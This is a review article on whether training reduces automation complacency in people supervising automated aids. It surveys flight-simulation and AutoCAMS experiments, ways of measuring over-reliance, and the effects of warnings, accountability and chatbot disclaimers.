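# Can training reduce automation complacency? Exposure to rare failures, knowledge of how a tool works, and working in teams

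## What complacency is, and why practice alone does not remove it

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to check it less than they should. On the rare occasion when the system fails, they may notice late or not at all. The research began in aviation, where pilots spend much of a flight watching equipment that nearly always works, and has since spread to air traffic control, process control and medicine. Engineers can redesign the system, while training departments can warn people, let them meet failures in training, teach them how the tool works, or add a second person. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, and most help only partly.

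Here, an aid is an automated system that alerts a person to a problem, recommends an action, or both. Complacency means checking an aid less than its actual reliability and the stakes call for. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. Researchers disagree about the last element. Some say a person can be called complacent only after an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because it defines a behaviour partly by its assumed outcome. The alternative is to compare how often a person checks with how often they should. The verification score is based on this idea. It is the share of the information needed to check an aid's advice that a person looked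 at before acting. By this standard, someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails, and does little harm when it does, is not complacent.

Automation bias is a related idea that concerns decisions more than monitoring. It means relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a driver misses an exit that the navigation app failed to announce, even though a large sign shows the right town. A commission error is following wrong advice even though available information contradicts it, as when the app directs a driver to turn left and the driver does so despite a no-entry sign.

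Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Much of the case for that view goes back to two experiments from the early 1990s.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. An earlier technical report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults, none of them pilots, did three tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched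 pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and supervised an engine monitor with four gauges whose pointers wobbled around the middle of the scale and occasionally shifted out of place.

Software normally caught these shifts, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks, two hours in all.

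Participants whose software had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose software varied in reliability. The difference was not statistically significant in the first block but was in every later block, so the neglect took only ten or twenty minutes to set in. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

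The design rules out several explanations for the gap between the groups. Both had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the monitoring by hand, and both responded equally fast. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so some neglect of the gauges may have been obedience. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap.

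Parasuraman and colleagues explained the gap with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. On this account, the view never settled when the software kept changing. This would also explain why, within the constant group, people whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block did not detect its failures significantly more often than people whose software missed two. That comparison involved only a dozen people, though, and later work suggests that the level of reliability matters as well as its constancy. In *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009) ran 120 non-pilots through a similar simulation at three fixed levels of reliability and found that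 high reliability increased complacency.

### What divided attention explains

In the second experiment of 1993, 16 people supervised the same engine monitor with nothing else to do. They detected about 97% of the failures, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were evidently easy to see, but people missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention, and missed the most when the software's reliability was constant.

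The variable-reliability group caught far more failures than the constant-reliability group and did no worse at tracking or managing fuel, so the extra checking seems to have taken very little attention from its other tasks. The constant-reliability group could probably have checked as much, so running out of attention across three tasks does not quite explain the failures it missed. The groups differed in how they divided their attention, by choice or without meaning to, and Merritt and colleagues accordingly describe complacency as a shift of attention away from the automated task and towards the manual ones. Such a shift can be sensible when the aid is very good, but someone still has to notice when the aid goes wrong.

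Catching an automation failure takes more than looking at the right part of the screen. Merritt and colleagues review eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed a failure had looked less at the relevant part of the screen than operators who caught it. But when researchers moved the engine monitor to the centre of the screen, and even laid it over the tracking task so that participants were already looking at it, people still missed failures. People concentrating on the tracking task can fail to notice a gauge in plain view.

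The attention account also has a gap when people have only one task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* ties complacency to handling several tasks at once, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites earlier findings of automation bias in people with a single task. A likely reason is that checking can itself be hard work. Checking a gauge takes only a glance, but to check a suggested diagnosis, a pathologist has to redo a good part of the diagnosis, which may discourage checking much as a second task would.

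### Practice, expertise and attention training

The participants in the 1993 experiment had practised for ten minutes, so they may have been complacent because they were new to the job. Indramani Singh, one of the three experimenters, spent much of the following decade testing this with colleagues at Banaras Hindu University in India. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) summarises the results. In one study, trainees did all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the software took over the engine monitor. The longer practice did not reduce complacency. A later series varied manual practice, practice with the automation running, and feedback on performance. None of the three significantly improved the detection of failures.

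*Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007) gives the fullest figures. Eighty non-pilots trained for 30 or 60 minutes with the engine monitor automated, then worked for an hour with software of constant or variable reliability. With constant reliability, the short-training group detected 39.2% of failures and the long-training group 42.5%. With variable reliability, the figures were 59.0% and 59.2%. The extra half-hour of training made people faster to respond and better at managing fuel, but hardly any better at detecting the software's failures.

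The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the extra training. Individuals differed greatly, and a calculation from the published test statistics puts the plausible effect between a loss of about 8 percentage points and a gain of about 11. Variable rather than constant reliability produced a gain of 18 points in the same experiment, well above even the top of that range. Some of that gain may reflect a greater readiness to press the key, because people with variable software also raised more false alarms. The experiment also had no group that skipped training with the automation, so it cannot show whether the first half-hour helped.

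An hour of laboratory practice is short compared with a career, so evidence from professionals is more telling. The 2008 review by Singh and colleagues describes a follow-up to the original experiment in which pilots showed similar complacency on the same kind of simulation. In air traffic control, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it worked, but when it was imperfect, the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that, in general, complacency affects both novices and experts and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". They also wrote that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, although experiments in which trainees experience failures of the aid give some reason to think this claim is too strong.

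If complacency comes from how people divide their attention, training them to divide it better looks more promising than training them on the tasks themselves. Metzger and colleagues tried this in 2000 with variable-priority training, in which trainees practise several tasks together and deliberately shift emphasis from one to another. They found a weak trend towards better monitoring, which fits the theory but is not enough to base a training programme on.

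By contrast, manual practice did help in another experiment in the 2008 review. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993) had people supervise the engine monitor at a constant 87.5% reliability for 40 minutes, then do the monitoring themselves for one ten-minute block. After the software took over again, they detected more of its failures than before. An extra 30 minutes of manual practice beforehand had made no measurable difference, so the benefit is very unlikely to have come from skill. The manual block came after complacency had had time to develop, and it made people check the gauges themselves again. This is a way of organising work and not a form of training, but it suggests that the timing of an experience may matter more than its length.

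### Two feedback loops

Parasuraman and Manzey combine these findings in a model that explains why practice does not remove complacency. In the model, a person's readiness to be complacent depends partly on the person, including their general trust in machines, and partly on the aid, above all on how reliable and consistent it is. Under a heavy workload, this readiness leads the person to shift their attention to the aid's output and skip some of the underlying information. The consequences depend on whether the aid was right.

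The automation is usually right, so nothing bad follows from the skipped check, and the person has saved some effort. This makes each later check a little easier to skip. Psychologists call the result of this first feedback loop learned carelessness, and it can develop without anyone deciding to be careless.

The second loop begins when a person experiences a failure of the aid. They then trust it less, return their attention to the underlying information, and check more thoroughly. A good aid triggers this loop far less often than the first. If an aid is right 999 times in 1,000, its user has 999 experiences that each slightly discourage checking for every one that encourages it, and that one may come during an emergency.

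On this view, ordinary practice does not remove complacency because practising with a working aid repeats the first loop, and practising without the aid involves neither loop. Experienced professionals have been through the first loop more often than anyone. This suggests setting off the second loop on purpose, by making the aid fail a few times in training, where the failure does no harm. This is called failure exposure. It moves a user's first failure, meaning the first error of the aid that this person meets, from the workplace into the simulator.

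The model is a synthesis of other people's experiments and not itself a test, and the 1993 data are a reason not to interpret it too simply. If failures alone made people watchful, participants with the poorer constant software should have been the most watchful, because they faced seven failures every ten minutes. Yet they still neglected the gauges. One plausible explanation is that participants may never have learned of the failures they missed, because an unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds without any penalty. For a failure to change behaviour, the trainee probably has to notice it and feel that it mattered. Even then, behaviour may not change, since feedback on performance made no difference in the experiments at Banaras Hindu University.

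### The same problem with current AI tools

Most of this evidence comes from simulators with simple software and a few gauges. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI with expert advisers from over 30 countries, finds that "automation bias persists with new AI tools" and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has grown since early 2025. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

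People in that task had no gauges or joysticks to attend to, yet needing to make a little extra effort was enough for them to let errors through, which agrees with the findings on single tasks. Bengio and colleagues say that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also cite research showing that a person's early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. This is encouraging for trainers, who can arrange those early interactions.

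## Measuring complacency before and after training

Researchers need a way to measure complacency before they can tell whether training reduces it. The most obvious measure is the number of failures that people miss, which the 1993 experiments used, but people can miss a failure even if they check as often as they should. A participant who glanced at the gauges once every 20 seconds would have caught only about half of the stray pointers, because each lasted ten seconds, and the other two tasks may have left no time to look more often. A careless participant can also seem careful, because they sometimes happen to look at the right moment. And in ordinary work, a good aid fails so rarely that there are almost no failures to count.

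### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. An article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, *Complacency*, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some signals, and it can be rational to check a system rarely if it rarely fails.

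Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, checking a recommendation takes 20 seconds and always exposes any error, and an uncaught error takes an hour to fix. Checking all 1,000 recommendations then takes 20,000 seconds and saves 3,600, so it wastes time. If the error takes ten hours to fix, the same checking saves 36,000 seconds and is worth doing. Checking breaks even when an error takes about five and a half hours to fix.

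Researchers can answer the objection by judging people's checking against a normative model of how much checking the situation calls for. Someone who checks that much is not complacent, even if they miss a failure.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a model of this kind for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the way with the lowest penalty. When they applied the model to earlier data, people whose software had constant, high reliability monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty than other people's monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient as the session went on. If reliable software had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so Bagheri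 and Jamieson doubted that complacency explained the poor monitoring.

Their result seriously challenges the usual account, although it depends on the costs they chose. In their model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the software was. That can hold only within limits, since nobody needs to check software that never fails. Participants may also have improved at the other tasks with practice, which would have freed some attention for the gauges.

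### The verification score

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin avoided the problem of costs by using a task in which they knew exactly what a full check involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open. An alarm then lights up, and the operator has to identify the fault, choose the right repair from a menu, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

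An aid can do some of this work. The simplest version only identifies the fault. A second version also lists the actions to take, and a third carries them out once the operator agrees with the diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis against the tank levels, valve flows and history graphs, but each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it shows for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the experimenters know what each person opened and when.

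For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings an operator must open to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. This gives the verification score an exact formula:

verification score = necessary readings opened before the first repair order ÷ all necessary readings

If a diagnosis takes four readings to confirm and the operator opens two of them before ordering the repair, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Opening the other two afterwards does not raise the score, and neither does opening readings irrelevant to the fault. The simplest faults take two readings to confirm, and faults of medium difficulty take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two control actions, because two different faults look alike until the operator intervenes in the system. Control actions count towards the score in the same way as readings.

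Whether complacency appears to grow can depend on which readings researchers count. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues also recorded how many readings people opened that were useful but not strictly necessary. This number fell steadily while people worked with the aid, so a count of all the readings opened would have suggested that complacency was growing. But people had learned which readings they could do without and kept opening the necessary ones, with an average score of 0.935 that did not change significantly over the session.

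The score did fall as checks required more work, averaging 0.976 for the simplest faults, 0.931 for those of medium difficulty and 0.911 for the hardest. On the hardest faults, people whose aid also carried out the repair checked less than the others. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the control actions, which took more effort.

A score below 1 does not by itself show complacency. The experimenters could reasonably expect full checks because they had warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. With a very reliable aid and little at stake, 0.5 might be enough. Someone running a training programme therefore has to decide what score the job requires, using the kind of arithmetic above, and then measure how far people fall short of it.

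### Looking without seeing

The same experiment showed a more serious limit of the score. Fifty-six engineering students learned to run the system in one long session and returned on another day for the experiment. Forty-two used one of the three versions of the aid for two hours, and the other 14 did everything by hand. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one.

Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid got it right. Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Their verification scores for that fault were perfect, so a trainer who looked only at the score would have passed them all.

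The time people spent on each reading may help explain why some followed the aid when it was wrong. Those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. The two groups' times had not differed while the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the people who followed the aid were still checking the readings but had stopped taking in what they saw. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it.

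Timing alone cannot show whether people noticed the contradiction, or why. Noticing it may have caused the extra time rather than resulted from it, and someone who saw the contradiction but dismissed it at once would have spent no longer than usual. So in a follow-up experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as people had decided about a wrong diagnosis and asked them what they had just checked and seen.

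Eleven people in that experiment followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one person knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that person could not clearly explain why. Ordinary forgetting probably does not explain the wrong reports, because only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked.

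Commission errors can therefore arise because people do not look, look without taking in what they see, or take it in and discount it. Discounting seems to have been rare here, although eleven people are too few to show how rare it is in general. The verification score detects only the failure to look. Eye-tracking has much the same weakness, since it records where people look and not what they notice. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

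A few questions straight after a decision can fill part of this gap, and they also work outside the laboratory. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use a similar method in a commercial test their institute is developing to measure how well people work with an AI assistant. Once candidates have handed in their work, they must answer questions about it without the assistant. Peh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, although many of those who struggled had written code that passed every test.

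### Rejecting correct advice

A person can catch every error an aid makes by rejecting everything it recommends. A test that counts only caught errors therefore gives suspicious people high scores, as Peh and colleagues point out, and training that merely makes people suspicious will appear to work. The test also has to count how often people reject correct advice, because training can reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong output) while increasing under-reliance (rejecting correct output), or the reverse.

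Suppose that a group judges 20 recommendations, half of them wrong, before a training course and another 20 of the same kind afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct advice accepted | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The group makes no more right decisions overall than it did before the course. It catches a third more errors but also rejects twice as much correct advice, so a report that counted only the errors caught would make the course look more effective than it was.

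Signal detection theory, which Peh and colleagues recommend for this purpose, separates the ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice from the general readiness to reject it. The measure of ability is d′:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of correct advice rejected)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and larger proportions become positive. Before training, d′ is z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. After training, it is z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. The group has become more likely to reject any advice, but no better at telling wrong advice from right.

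This matters more at work than in the test, because most real aids are wrong much less than half of the time. Suppose the group returns to an aid that is wrong once in 100 recommendations and keeps rejecting advice at the same rates. In every 1,000 recommendations, the group will miss two errors, down from four before training, but reject 396 correct recommendations, up from 198. The training is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 99 times as much harm as needlessly rejecting correct advice, which may be true for a cancer diagnosis but is unlikely for a spelling correction.

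Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, someone who accepted every diagnosis without checking would have been right about 18 of 19 faults, or 95%. The people who worked by hand identified about 91% of the ordinary faults over the same period. Accepting everything would therefore score higher than competent manual work, because one serious failure hardly affects the average. Reporting the two kinds of error separately is safer, and lets people who know the job decide how much each one matters.

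In that experiment, people with an aid hardly ever got a fault wrong when the aid was right, so careful checking does not have to lead people to reject correct advice. But clear-cut readings in a simulator make it easy to confirm that an aid is right. Where the evidence is more ambiguous, the test needs to include correct advice that looks doubtful. Peh and colleagues suggest placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that people who reject everything that seems odd lose marks.

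### Too few failures

A realistic test contains very few failures, so it produces very little data. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, each person received one wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people whose aid only named the fault, 6 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 67%. The experiment found no significant difference between the three versions of the aid, but it could have detected only a very large one. To have a good chance of showing that training cuts such errors from 40% to 20%, a study with one failure per person needs about 80 people in each group, which is more trainees than most training departments have at once.

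A single failure provides even less information about an individual. If a test contains only one error, a person's detection rate can only be 100% or 0%, and d′ cannot be calculated from either rate because z becomes infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number of errors caught and one to the number presented, which changes these rates to 75% and 25%. Peh and colleagues advise combining several tests before estimating how well a person can detect errors.

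Adding more failures to each test would provide more data, but it would also change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. People who have just seen an aid fail tend to check it more carefully, and each person can experience a first failure only once. This is a particular problem when researchers test the same people before and after training, because a failure in the first test is itself a form of training and may account for any improvement in the second.

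One solution is to randomly assign people to training or no training, then let both groups encounter their first failure. Trainers who also want to measure complacency before the course can use the verification score, which does not require the aid to fail. The first AutoCAMS experiment produced 18 scores for each person before anything went wrong. This is a large practical advantage, although a good score does not guarantee that people take in what they look at.

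People may also behave differently in a test because nothing depends on the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them decisions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers have a reason to finish quickly. Studies in which experts did something close to their own job found much weaker bias or none.

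The comparison does not prove that having something at stake prevents the bias, because the studies also differed in other ways. Most of those that found the bias involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check. Experienced air traffic controllers have also shown complacency in simulations of their own work. Still, Ziadeh and Knoche give good reason to be careful with results from online workers, which may exaggerate how much bias professionals show. A course that makes hurried workers slow down may do little for people who already take care.

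Laboratory studies can also err in the opposite direction. The students in the AutoCAMS experiments used the aid for a few hours, whereas operators at work may use one for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much this difference affected their results. A test at the end of a course has the same weakness, because people have had little time to become complacent by then.

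## Warning users that the tool can fail

The simplest way to prepare users is to tell them, without any practice, that the aid can fail or that people tend to rely on it too much. This briefing takes a few minutes, and a company can print a short version under every answer its chatbot gives. Its effect is hard to measure because many experiments on complacency already include a warning. Parasuraman's participants in 1993 knew that the software would miss some malfunctions, and Manzey's engineering students knew that their aid was not perfect, so both experiments measured the complacency that remained after a warning.

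### Knowing that the aid is imperfect

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which people distrusted an aid and still failed to check it. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges moved into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the other half had to notice the events themselves.

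The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six directions that the gauges or the map contradicted. These students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

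These students remembered the warning. Asked afterwards how reliable the aid had been, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, but it had actually announced 94%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias, but in this case that would have meant telling the students that the aid was more reliable than they thought.

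The students gave their estimates at the end, so some of their distrust may have come from failures they noticed along the way. This also makes it hard to interpret the report's finding that students who thought the aid had given more wrong directions made fewer errors. (Skitka's written summary reverses this correlation, but the table of correlations is clear.) Distrust may have made them careful, or careful students may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes. Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

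Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. People would have lost that gain if a briefing had persuaded them to ignore the aid, so a good briefing has to make people check the aid while they keep using it.

### Ordering people to check, and explaining why

Skitka's next experiment compared three ways of briefing people on the same task. It involved 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs, and it lasted four flights instead of eight. All of them heard that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The rest of the instruction differed:

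| Instruction | What the experimenters told participants | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's directions against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| Order to verify | They must check every direction | 3.31 |
| Explanation | They must check every direction; people tend to over-rely on aids, which leads to omission errors and commission errors, and here is how each one happens | 2.59 |

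For half of the participants in each group, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every direction from the aid.

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with normal instruction, but the on-screen prompt made no difference. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In their 2000 paper on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teaching people about the bias had reduced only commission errors. But the 32 individuals or pairs in each instruction group were probably too few to detect a reduction of half an omission error.

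The published means and standard deviations support only half of Skitka's claim that the group given the explanation did significantly better than both of the others. A calculation from them suggests that this group made between 0.4 and 2.1 fewer errors than the group given normal instruction. Its advantage over the group given only the order is much less certain, ranging from 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more. The order may also have helped a little, since its plausible effect compared with normal instruction ranges from 1.5 fewer errors to 0.4 more. The result is commonly read as showing that explaining works and ordering does not, but these figures don't rule out a benefit from ordering.

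If the explanation did add something, it may have helped people recognize their own failures to check. People who are told that they must check may believe that they already do. An explanation of commission errors describes a specific failure, such as pressing the button because the aid recommended it, even though the gauge is in its normal range. People also learn from it that the failure is common, which may make it easier for them to suspect it in themselves.

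This would fit the difference between the two kinds of error. A direction from the aid can remind people of the briefing, but when the aid misses an event, nothing appears on the screen to remind them. They can catch the event only by continuing to scan the gauges while steering, which is just as much work when they know about omission errors. The "Verify" prompt reminded people to check but didn't give them a reason to. It also appeared beside every direction, most of them correct, so people probably learned to ignore it, just as they learn to skip checks.

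Students who had just heard about two types of error may instead have guessed that the experimenters were counting their errors. Omission errors should then have fallen as well, unless the students were unwilling to scan constantly. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is easy to read as a denial that they help at all. If "prevent" means "eliminate", their conclusion is compatible with this experiment. Students who heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directions, down from 64% with normal instruction. A third fewer wrong actions is a good return on a few minutes of talk, at least if the effect lasts and carries over to professionals. The experiment gives little help with either condition. The flights took about half an hour and began soon after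 the briefing, and in a related study instruction did not help airline pilots. (Working in pairs did not help the students either.)

### Making people answerable

A briefing can also tell people that they will be held accountable. In another flight simulation, with 181 participants, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These people checked the aid more and made fewer errors than people who were not accountable.

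The result may show only that people try harder when they expect to justify themselves. That would still be useful to know, because it would mean people can partly control the errors. But accountability would then be a condition of the job more than something a course can teach, and it presumably works for as long as people believe someone will ask them to explain.

A sense of accountability is difficult to impose. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, placed accountability demands on pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. In a later look at the same data, they found that pilots who felt accountable had done better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had similarly reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made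 fewer errors. A conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, so neither result shows that making people feel accountable would lead them to check more.

One later experiment does point to an effect of imposed accountability, though under unusual conditions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people plenty of reason to check it, whereas complacency is mainly a problem with much more reliable aids.

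### Two reasons to check a hiring tool

In the flight experiments, students pressed buttons under time pressure. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied the question in an office task and compared two reasons for checking. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, acted as recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. They used a dashboard whose opening page rated every applicant's suitability. From there, participants could open pages on each applicant's education, work experience and personality, and from those pages they could open a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

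Kupfer and colleagues built three mistakes into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Only the middle layer of pages revealed these mistakes.

A control group read a plain description of the dashboard. A second group also read an explanation of how the AI system calculated its ratings, and a warning that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, that participants were therefore obliged to verify the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

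People who read the warning about errors checked more in both tasks. In the first, they opened about 15 of the detailed applicant pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they opened more of the chatbot transcripts and spent longer on them. The text about responsibility did not significantly increase checking, although people who read it said they felt more responsible.

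Kupfer and colleagues compared nine measures of checking in each of two tasks, and only four of the eighteen comparisons showed a significant benefit from the warning. Three of those four concerned the transcripts, where the dashboard's mistakes were not visible. The warning seems to have made people look at more material without helping them decide where to look.

Neither text led to better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five most suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more tended to choose better, but the extra checking prompted by the warning was too little, or in the wrong place, to produce a measurable improvement. People who read the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, at 4.3 against 3.7 on a five-point scale. A briefing may therefore leave trainees more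 confident in decisions that are no better than before.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

Many people now see this kind of warning in small print on a chatbot's screen. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar wording in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

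Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The warning had little reliance to reduce, because these students already gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research. The trial was also too small to show whether the warning had an effect, since its results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made each case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial measured how far the warning made the advice less persuasive but not whether it helped students catch errors.

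Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with known answers so they could separate good reliance from bad. They asked 400 people to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. People first answered by themselves, then saw a language model's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw the advice alone. Others saw it with a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that hinted at the answer without stating it.

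These measures tended to make people rely less on the model overall, so they followed less of its advice, both right and wrong. Only the disclaimer made people better at following the model when it was right and their own judgment when it was wrong, and it did so on the logic problems but not on the jars. This may be because a warning to verify is of little use when people can't check the answer. They could reread a logic problem, but they couldn't count beans hidden behind other beans.

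The study's design probably also favoured the disclaimer. Bo and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, to engage them in the task. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at work often has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI systems for practical tasks. It finds that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A warning is supposed to change each of these in turn, and it can fail at any step. In one experiment the review describes, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular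 false statements.

Nearly all of the 18 studies measured reliance, and only two looked at scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers usually cannot tell whether people ignored it, believed it but did not check, or checked and missed the error. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. Blanchard and colleagues think telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising, though they consider the evidence limited.

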